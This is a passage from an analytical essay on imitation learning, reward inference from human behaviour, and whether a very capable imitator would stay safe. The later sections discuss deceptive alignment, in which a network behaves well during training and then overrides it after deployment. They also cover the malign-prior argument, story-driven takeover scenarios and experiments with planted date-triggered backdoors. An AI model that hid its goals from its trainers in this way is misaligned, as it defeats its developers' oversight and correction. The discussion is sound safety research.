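They also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates, and fine-tuning did better on all five tests of reasoning. They don't claim this holds generally, because the methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, likewise attributes the gap to data and tries to close it by filtering the training examples. The slogan that fine-tuning memorises is therefore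 too strong. It describes what happened with unchanging prompts and bare answers, and short training can make fine-tuning look worse than it is.

### Learning from one's own actions without a reward

Demonstrations show what an expert did, but not what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, provides this missing information without using rewards. At each point in a recording of an expert, the agent tries some actions of its own and sees what follows. In one version it learns to predict the results, and in the other it writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better and trains on that.

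Both versions beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks, with each of three language models. On a simulated shopping website, the largest model succeeded 47.3% of the time with imitation alone and 58.6% of the time when it also learned to predict results. With this prediction training, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation trained on all of them.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from each starting point, using the same settings. On the shopping site, the imitator's score rose from 47.3% to 80.5%, and the score of the agent that had learned to predict results rose from 58.6% to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-trained model, without demonstrations, was unstable and scored lowest on all three benchmarks where they tried it. In these experiments, training on reward improved scores more than training on the agent's own experience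 did, but the final score depended on what the agent had learned beforehand.

### How a copy can beat the people it copied

Suppose three chess players each miss the best move in a different third of positions, so that in every position two of the three find it. A perfect copy of the group plays each move as often as the group does, so it finds the best move two thirds of the time, like each player. A copy that always plays the group's most common move finds the best move every time.

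Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this in *Transcendence*. If every player is equally likely to supply each example, a model that exactly copies their combined behaviour can't outscore the best player, because its expected score is the average of theirs. It can outscore the best player if it samples at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely choices. At the lowest temperature, it in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

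Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with networks that learned chess only from the text of Lichess games, without a board or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a weak player would blunder and lose the game. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games, since a vote only helps when people make different mistakes.

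The networks beat their models by becoming less like them.

Voting isn't the only route. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three, and tested them by training a small language model on texts by simulated experts about an invented world:

- **Cancelling errors.** Each expert knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest in their own way. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it chose its likeliest answer. When it sampled in proportion to its probabilities, it stayed close to 20%.
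- **Choosing the right source.** Lawyers write more about law than other people do. If experts mostly write about what they know, a model that copies everyone will mostly copy the right person on each subject.
- **Combining knowledge.** One expert may know who founded a company and another where that founder was born. A model that learns from both may be able to say where the company's founder was born, which neither expert could.

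The first route fails when people share a mistake. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they were better at predicting what people write. Those models are long out of date, but choosing the most likely answer still makes a shared error more certain.

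The second route can still help a copy if someone in the data knows better and writes about the subject often enough. None of the three routes explains how a copy could discover something that nobody knew and that doesn't follow quickly from what people knew. To do that, a system needs a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones.

### The theorems of 2026

Systems that combine imitation with reward have now solved problems that people had not. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in a post titled *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best result within a set of linear limits. It is the first such algorithm that is efficient however many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial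 Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. That proof passed the proof checker Lean.

The same month, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on certain problems. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

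A vote among human writers could not have produced these proofs, because nobody had written them. In mathematics, then, models that learn first from human text and then from reward can go beyond existing human work. The result may not carry over to medicine or politics. A computer can check a proof, much as the rules of Go determine who has won, but most of what people do can't be tested this way.

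The proofs are much weaker evidence about how to divide the credit between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training gives a model centuries of mathematical technique, and reinforcement learning can teach it to search longer and to drop ideas that don't work, but a finished proof doesn't show how much each contributed. The smaller experiments help only a little. Reinforcement learning failed without fine-tuning in Chu and colleagues' card game, but they point out that DeepSeek-R1's developers found it could work without that step. Both models had still learned from an enormous amount of human text beforehand. To measure what that text contributes, researchers would have to train a comparable model without it. Until then, the theorems are consistent both with Byrnes's estimate that almost all of a language model's ability comes from imitation and with a much lower estimate.

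## Can people's goals be read from their behaviour?

A proof checker can reward a correct proof, but no similar test exists for what somebody wants from their career or their city. The main proposal for goals like these is to infer the reward from what people do. However, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the goals behind it, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour and people often fail to do what would serve their goals.

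### Different rewards, same behaviour

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, just as a reward of zero does. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin excludes constant rewards. It doesn't exclude potential shaping, which changes the reward but leaves every comparison between policies as it was. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the formula:

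R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. γ is the discount factor, and Φ can assign any number to each state. Someone who passes through a state gains γΦ on arriving and loses Φ on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by an extra factor of γ, and the gain and loss cancel.

Take a commuter who can go from home straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be −20 for the café and 0 for the other two states:

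| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 2 | −16 |
| Café to office | 5 | 25 |
| Home straight to office | 5 | 5 |
| Total by way of the café | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | −16 + 0.9 × 25 = 6.5 |

The commuter enjoys the café under the original reward, but under the shaped reward they hate going there and are hugely relieved to leave. They stop at the café in both cases because 6.5 is more than 5. A machine planning the trip with the same discount factor would also choose the same route under either reward, so this ambiguity is harmless unless something else is wrong.

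### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

People's mistakes create a worse ambiguity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. A system that assumes people overvalue the near future might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and so delete the draft to let the student write it again.

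Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, with all its biases and blunders. The person's behaviour is the policy

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

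Several of the possible splits are absurd, yet fit the behaviour perfectly:

- **No goals.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the person's behaviour regardless.
- **No mistakes.** The person earns 1 point for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The student wanted to miss the deadline in exactly that way.
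- **Nothing but mistakes.** The person loses 1 point for each action they take, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **Everything reversed.** Take the most sensible account of the person, reverse every goal, and reverse the planner so that it works against its goals as effectively as the original worked for them. The student wanted to fail, and did as much work as they did only because they are so bad at failing.

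A machine that maximised the reward from the "no mistakes" split would simply imitate the person, while one that maximised the reversed reward would work against them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

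When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three absurd splits are about as simple as the behaviour, since each consists of it plus a few lines of code. Reversing a sensible account adds little more than two minus signs, so preferring simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed account either.

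A sensible account probably needs more than the behaviour, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of their behaviour includes what they paid, but not how much of the price was an error. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when somebody argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the case as a conjecture. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account is the shortest. They argue that counting the program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

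The rewards inferred for the person in the earlier example, who picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, depend heavily on the assumed planner. In the maximum-entropy model, the inferred difference in reward is ln 4 divided by β, the assumed reliability of the person's choices. A negative β describes a person who tends to choose what they like less.

| Assumed β | Inferred R(A) − R(B) | Predicted share of A | What a machine that maximises the reward picks |
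|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% | always A |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80% | always A |
| −1 | −1.39 | 80% | always B |

All three assumptions predict the choices equally well, so a million more observations with the same proportions wouldn't favour any of them.

### Which wrong assumptions do damage

Misspecification is a more practical worry than perfect anti-rationality, which nobody seriously attributes to people. It occurs when the assumed model of people doesn't match how they really behave. Every model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors still leave the inferred goals roughly correct.

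Misjudging how reliably people choose is fairly harmless. Changing β from 1 to 2 halves the inferred gap but leaves A ahead. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the usual model of noisy choice, any positive β gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly if the rest of the model is right. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the person can make almost any pattern of mistakes, provided they choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. There is no such room for error when the model assumes that people always act optimally.

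Assuming the wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose an observer assumes the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 when it is 0.8. The observer can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, because at 0.9 they always lead to the same behaviour. At 0.8, the café route is worth 6 under the original reward but only 4 under the shaped one. Going straight to the office is worth 5, so an observer who picks the wrong reward would recommend the wrong route.

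A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't remove the danger. If the true value is 0.89, setting Φ to −200 for the café has the same effect, with rewards of −178 for going there and 205 for leaving. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, the typical distance between two unrelated rewards.

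How people discount future rewards is hard to describe with one number. Shah and colleagues give the example of people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow. No fixed discount factor produces this reversal, but Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume one.

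Errors about how the world works, or about how the person thinks it works, are just as serious. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, someone who steps to the right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse the signs for steps to the left. Stepping right on the slippery floor averages 1 point under either reward, and stepping left averages −1, so the person steps right in both cases. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the person steps right under the first reward and left under the second.

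These are worst cases, and a reward of −178 for entering a café is hardly plausible. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could exclude such cases, provided the true reward remains possible. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that a tiny error in the model of a person can ruin the inference, but their example is a person constructed to have biases on exactly the recorded actions. If the data single out one best-fitting reward, and the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward in a certain way, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the real person and the model.

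Hong and colleagues tested this on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the landing pad was. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards a clone of their actual play. But the pad's position was the only unknown, so the kind of ambiguity that potential shaping creates could not arise. The result is encouraging for narrow tasks where the designers already know what kind of thing people want, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could infer everything a person values.

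Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that treating them as noisily rational could give worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behaviour altogether. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes that the person considered both concludes that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

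However, a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward was. After watching them, the observer gave the true reward a probability of roughly 25%, no better than a blind guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them raised the probability to about 50%. Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the observer was wrong about its strength.

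### Proposed ways out

One response is to watch people in several environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when observing two people who share a reward is enough to identify it up to a constant. A second commuter with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.8 would stop at the café under the original reward but go straight to the office under the shaped one, so watching both commuters lets us tell the two rewards apart. With three states there are six unknown numbers, one for each state and person, and the observations must determine all but one of them.

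This assumes that both people are noisily rational in the same known way, that they share a reward, and that the observer knows both discount factors. It also fails when part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for sunny days would not change anyone's behaviour, so an observer could not infer it from behaviour. This matters only if the machine can change the weather. The reversed planner is a bigger problem because the reversal works in every environment, so observing people in more environments cannot rule it out.

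Asking people to compare results avoids some planning errors. A commuter can say which of two finished trips they preferred without having to find either route. The usual formula for comparisons still relies on people tending to choose what they like better, and it treats errors of judgement as noise. Asking people to explain their choices relies on them knowing their reasons and reporting them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. Their theorem also applies to explanations, because explaining is itself behaviour. In practice, an explanation can still rule out many plausible accounts, for instance if the student says they had expected to finish in two weeks.

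A more direct response is to assume something about human rationality that observation can't prove. Even the weak assumption that people serve their goals more often than they work against them excludes the negative β in the table. It doesn't exclude the split in which people never make mistakes, so the designers also need assumptions about which goals are plausible or which biases are common. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data, but nobody has shown which ones.

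They also suggest examining how a decision comes about. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob bets as if he has them, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may have judged by the odds on the cards, expected to win and wanted the money, or she may have judged by Bob's confidence, expected to lose and wanted to flatter him by letting him win. A record of her reasoning would show which goal she had. This assumes that an observer can tell what each part of the reasoning represents, which is much harder with a brain than with a program with named variables.

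Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. Simulated people moved around small mazes containing good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to represent how each person planned, used it to infer what the person wanted, and measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals:

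| How the network represented planning | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy planning | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the goals, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the goals, with no such start | 2.6% |

The network in the last row was the best at predicting behaviour, even though it was nearly useless for inferring goals. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 59.8% to 63.6% for the others in the table. It had learned a combination of goals and planning that fitted the behaviour but had almost nothing to do with what the people wanted, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is possible.

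The two successful ways of learning biases both assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One was also given the right goals for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, and the other also assumed that people are close to rational. The networks also planned imperfectly. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning method reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

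Language models could supply many of the assumptions that these methods lack. Their training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, so a model can attribute the student's missed deadline to optimism about the work without anyone programming in that bias. Developers who rely on such explanations assume that people's usual explanations are right, or that a machine should follow them anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so developers would also have to decide whose explanations to use. A model's skill at predicting people wouldn't show that its explanations are right, since the best predictor in the maze experiment was nearly useless for identifying goals.

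### What imitation avoids, and what it keeps

An imitator doesn't have to separate goals from planning. A clone of the person in the table picks A 80% of the time whether β is 1, 2 or −1, so a false theory of human rationality can't make it act against the person's preferences. A false theory can have that effect in an assistance game, because the robot still needs a model of how the person's choices depend on their preferences.

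However, an imitator copies people's mistakes along with their goals, so a faithful clone of the graduate student would also miss the deadline. Removing the mistakes again requires telling them apart from the goals. Favouring the most common choices, as the chess networks did, works only where people choose well more often than badly. Recordings of drivers who usually speed don't show whether those drivers would consider speeding a mistake.

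## Would a very capable imitator stay safe?

We would expect a car that copies drivers to speed as they do, but not to drive onto the pavement to save a minute. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that a very good imitator of people would neither take control of humanity nor let it die out. Their argument is about a system that already behaves as people do. Training only adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts records of human behaviour well, and several researchers have described how a model could do that and then act quite differently.

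Cohen and Hutter reply to six of these arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the rest. Not everyone who proposed one thinks it likely. Paul Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and the writer Gwern Branwen offered another as a scenario worth discussing.

### Predicting people and thinking like them

An AI trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explains in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the line from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this with large primes, but a model that did would have a lower loss, so the training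 objective favours abilities the writer didn't need.

Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make. A tired typist makes a slip without trying, but a model has to predict which slip that typist will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being prone to them. He concludes that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being a person, and that it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it thought the way people do.

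Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that human ability doesn't limit how capable the model can become, but rejected the comparison behind the conclusion. Brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. To find the Higgs boson, for example, physicists had to predict the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that how a system thinks depends on its structure and limited resources, not on what perfect performance would require. Predicting a person's random slips is seldom worth the effort, but the most efficient way to predict their habitual mistakes is often to copy the process that causes them, which would make the model more like a person.

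Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that human-level ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task. A later reviewer thought this claim was much weaker than the post's title, and added that how a system thinks depends on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder.

Kulveit is right that difficulty doesn't imply inhuman thinking. But a model could still think in inhuman ways, because its training loss depends only on how well it predicts what people did, not on how they decided. Centaur, for instance, kept predicting psychology participants' choices well even when its instructions called for a different answer. An inhuman method isn't dangerous in itself, but it gives us less reason to expect the model to keep matching people in situations nobody has recorded. Researchers could test how much this matters by taking models that predict people equally well, measuring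 how closely each one's internal steps resemble human reasoning, and comparing how well they match people on unfamiliar tasks.

Yudkowsky argued for danger more directly in a January 2023 tweet, saying that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that having this ability is different from using it to act on the world. An imitator predicting a factory manager might work out which emails would get computers built, but the computers don't get built unless something sends the emails. If the imitator's output does go to an email account, it sends the emails the manager would have sent. This reply seems sufficient, because the tweet doesn't explain why the system would act on any plan other than the manager's.

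In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the system that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and could best achieve it by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest model of its effects ends when the calculation does and leaves out the outside world. It could learn otherwise if a calculation disturbed the hardware in a way that affected the outside world, but engineers build computers to prevent that, so the first such disturbance is unlikely to happen by accident.

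In Branwen's scenario, a model reads its own recent output, takes it for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter accept that someone could arrange this on purpose, as the makers of a program called ChaosGPT did. But they argue that an imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that works. Yudkowsky's actress analogy supports this, since a brilliant predictor playing a novelist writes only what the novelist would. Even a bad plan can do damage, however, if the system is connected to real tools.

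### A planner without a person's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model that imitates them and favours simple explanations should learn something close to their planning process, but not exactly that process. Krueger worries that the model might leave out a limit on human planning. For example, a person may look only a certain distance ahead, or stop caring about a goal after achieving enough of it.

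Suppose someone has no use for more than 10 million dollars, and their utility from x million dollars is min(x, 10). The records contain no choice in which anyone could win more than 10 million, so a planner with utility x would have made the same choices. If both are then offered either 10 million for certain or a 1% chance of 10 trillion, the certain option is worth 10 to each of them. The gamble is worth only 0.1 to the person, who takes the 10 million, but it is worth 100,000 to the planner, which takes the gamble.

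A model that gives simpler explanations more weight may even assign the wrong planner a higher probability. If leaving out the limit shortens the description by 20 bits, the planner without it starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. A few informative records would reverse this. If the person always turns down such gambles and that planner would do so only 1% of the time, each refusal divides the planner's odds by 100. After four refusals, the odds are about 95 to 1 against it.

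Cohen and Hutter think the records are full of such evidence. They restate Krueger's worry as a model learning to do something optimally instead of as a person would. They reply that behaving optimally in this sense would mean first taking over the world to make sure of success, which nobody has ever done. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from an agent that would do that. They also think a model that planned like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few would be strangely complicated. If a small change would make the model fit the data better, they expect training to find it.

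This answers their version better than it answers Krueger's. An author who spends hours on a paragraph never had the chance to take over the world, so the effort doesn't show that they would decline it. A planner with no limits but only human abilities might have done the same. The relevant evidence comes from people who could easily have had more but stopped, for instance by retiring early or turning down a promotion. Records of such choices exist, but they involve modest amounts of money and power, so they constrain a model much less when the stakes are enormous.

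Krueger was very unsure how serious the problem is. Small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless, and designers may be able to restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan. Researchers could test the problem fairly directly with simulated demonstrators. They could program planners that look ten steps ahead, record them on tasks where looking further would make no difference, and train a network to imitate them. They could then test the network on tasks where looking further does matter, and count how many examples of the planners on such tasks they must add to the training data before the network learns the ten-step limit.

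### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Christiano's argument applies to an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the data are one person's keystrokes. One straightforward program for producing them specifies the laws of physics, how the universe began, and which keyboard on which planet the data come from. Specifying the keyboard takes many bits, because nothing in physics singles it out.

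A stranger program might be shorter. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument, whose steps are roughly these:

1. Some very short programs describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of this life might want to influence other universes, including ours.
3. It could try by producing data that an important predictor elsewhere might be trying to predict, such as the keystrokes. If it guesses correctly, the program that describes its universe fits the data and gains weight.
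4. At a moment that matters, it produces something false, and an imitator that relies on this program acts on it.

The dispute is about the lengths of programs. If the strange program is 10 bits shorter than the straightforward one, it starts with about 1,000 times as much weight.

Cohen and Hutter reply that involving the inhabitants doesn't remove the information needed to specify the keyboard, since they can find it only by luck. The predictor can also leave the inhabitants out of its explanation, and "the data come from an important world" seems simpler than "somebody is broadcasting data from an important world". If it weren't simpler, they add, we should suspect that somebody is broadcasting our own experiences to us.

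The researcher Cole Wyeth was also sceptical at first, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he now sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument. The ideal predictor's prior doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it doesn't favour places where somebody might have built one. A program without inhabitants would have to define such places from scratch, whereas in a universe where intelligence evolves, the laws of physics already supply most of the definition. Whether Cohen and Hutter's shortcut is shorter therefore depends on how many bits it takes to define "important", which nobody knows.

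Wyeth still guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice. The other universe would need simple laws, life that evolves fairly early, a great deal of computing power, and inhabitants who care very much about influencing universes they can never visit. The predictor would also give that universe's program less weight as time passed without any interference. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty, which is that no computer can run the ideal predictor, so the inhabitants couldn't run it or simulate anyone using it.

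In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter preferred a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, so a computer could run it in principle. If a K-bit program predicts the data well, this version makes only about K bits' worth of mistakes in total beyond that program's own. Another commenter replied that a hypothesis with goals could save its mistakes until they were most useful. This objection is fair, because a limit on total error doesn't limit the harm that one error can do.

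Cohen and Hutter haven't refuted the argument as it applies to the ideal predictor. A neural network differs greatly from that predictor, because it can't simulate a universe and its training examines only a tiny fraction of possible programs. Experiments can test only a small part of the argument. On a toy computer, researchers could run all the programs of up to 30 bits, about two billion of them, keep those that reproduce the start of a sequence, and count how many later depart from it. This would show how often short programs fit the data for a long time and then diverge, but programs that small wouldn't contain agents with motives.

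### A goal that bides its time

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. In what the paper calls deceptive alignment, the network behaves well during training only because bad behaviour would lead the training process to change its goal.

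They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training doesn't change its goal, and it reaches B on the other three.

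For this to happen, the network must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues don't restrict the idea to machines trained on reward. They suggest that predicting people might require something like human judgement, including motives, and that a system could reuse this to pursue its own goals.

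Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples of deception all involve reinforcement learning, so they construct one involving an imitator. One part of the network predicts what a person would do. A second part has its own goal. It passes on that prediction during training, then overrides it after the developers deploy the system.

They doubt that the scheming part would have the beliefs it needs. Nothing it does in training has any visible effect on the world, so it has no reason to think that anything exists after the current calculation, let alone that developers will deploy it. This is less convincing for language models, whose training text includes detailed accounts of how developers train and deploy language models. A model might represent these facts without applying them to itself, and Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner can work without any idea of what "it" is. Kulveit, von Stengel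 and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, likewise concluded that language models lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. Models that work as agents now have a tighter loop, because they can run a program and read its output before choosing their next step.

Their other reply concerns what training does to the scheming part. As a simplification, let p be the probability that the predicting part gives to the action a person took, u the probability that the scheming part's own preferred behaviour gives it, and c the weight the scheming part puts on the prediction. The network as a whole then gives the person's action the probability

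c p + (1 − c) u

If p is 0.5, u is 0.01 and c is 0.9, the result is 0.451. Raising c to 1 increases it to 0.5, so training pushes c towards 1 whenever the prediction is the better guide. If part of the network always outputs 1, a constant could do the same job. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace that part with the constant and use its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions to the prediction. If the two parts share parameters, they expect the ability to scheme to fade, much as a network that has learned to identify both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if all further training used pictures.

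The argument's weak point is that a successful schemer already keeps c at 1 throughout training, so training puts no pressure on c itself. What the scheming part would do after deployment never affects the loss. The only remaining pressure is a general one against wasting parameters, which may be slight in a large network with spare capacity. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. It does show an important difference from reinforcement learning, where the part that pursues a goal may also be the part that finds high-reward actions, so training would tend to preserve it.

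Developers could test how durable such a goal is by planting one. They might train a network to misbehave only when the date in its prompt is later than any date in the rest of its training. They could then continue training by pure imitation and measure how long the behaviour lasts in networks of different sizes. Repeating this with reinforcement learning instead of imitation would test whether the behaviour lasts longer under one method than the other. The experiment can't show how likely a hidden goal is to arise on its own.

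### From a perfect copy to a real one

Even if all six arguments fail, Cohen and Hutter have shown only that near-perfect imitation is safe. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance, at each decision, of doing something no person would do. This raises its average loss by about 0.000001, which no developer would notice. If copies of the model make a billion decisions a day, they do something no person would do about 1,000 times a day.

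Cohen and colleagues, in their work on the imitator that asks for help, explain why rare events deserve this attention. People keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%, so an increase from one in a billion to 1% is much more worrying than an increase from 1% to 2%. Their theorem doesn't cover imitators that can only approximate the person, but they think it plausible that a close approximation would also be safe, provided that the approximation itself seldom causes disasters. Researchers could investigate this by cloning computer programs instead of people. They would know exactly which actions the programs never take, so they could measure how often the clones take them, how quickly that rate falls with more data, and whether unusual inputs raise it.

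Matthew Barnett objected that even if a system perfectly matched the records of human behaviour, we still wouldn't know what it would do with powers no person has had. Barnett thinks imitators are safe because they probably won't become that powerful, but that reason doesn't apply to one that does. Vasco Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. Barnett found it very plausible that some people would gain it suddenly if they could.

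Wyeth is more hopeful in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, arguing that developers with a faithful simulation of a trustworthy person could run it faster as computers improved, and so would have a trustworthy, superhuman safety researcher. This assumes that the person would remain trustworthy after a thousand years of thought, or while working alongside a thousand copies of themselves. If the person would become corrupt under those conditions, a faithful simulation would too.

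Long-running games could provide some evidence. Researchers could give a few players more turns, AI helpers and authority over the other players, then check whether an imitator trained only on ordinary players predicts what the powerful ones do. Players know that a game isn't real, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of how people would use real power, though bad behaviour would be more informative.

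Some people do great harm with the power they already have. Developers can choose whose example answers to copy in supervised fine-tuning, but pre-training uses text from an enormous range of writers, and a faithful model of that text can continue a violent extremist's manifesto as readily as a recipe. Geoffrey Miller warned about people who want mass death, and Grilo replied that such groups can't afford to train the most capable models. But somebody else's model may already have learned to imitate them, and the right prompt would be enough to make it do so. To measure the risk, developers could train several small models on text with different known proportions of harmful writing, then compare how often each model behaves harmfully when given ordinary requests and when given text that resembles the harmful writing.

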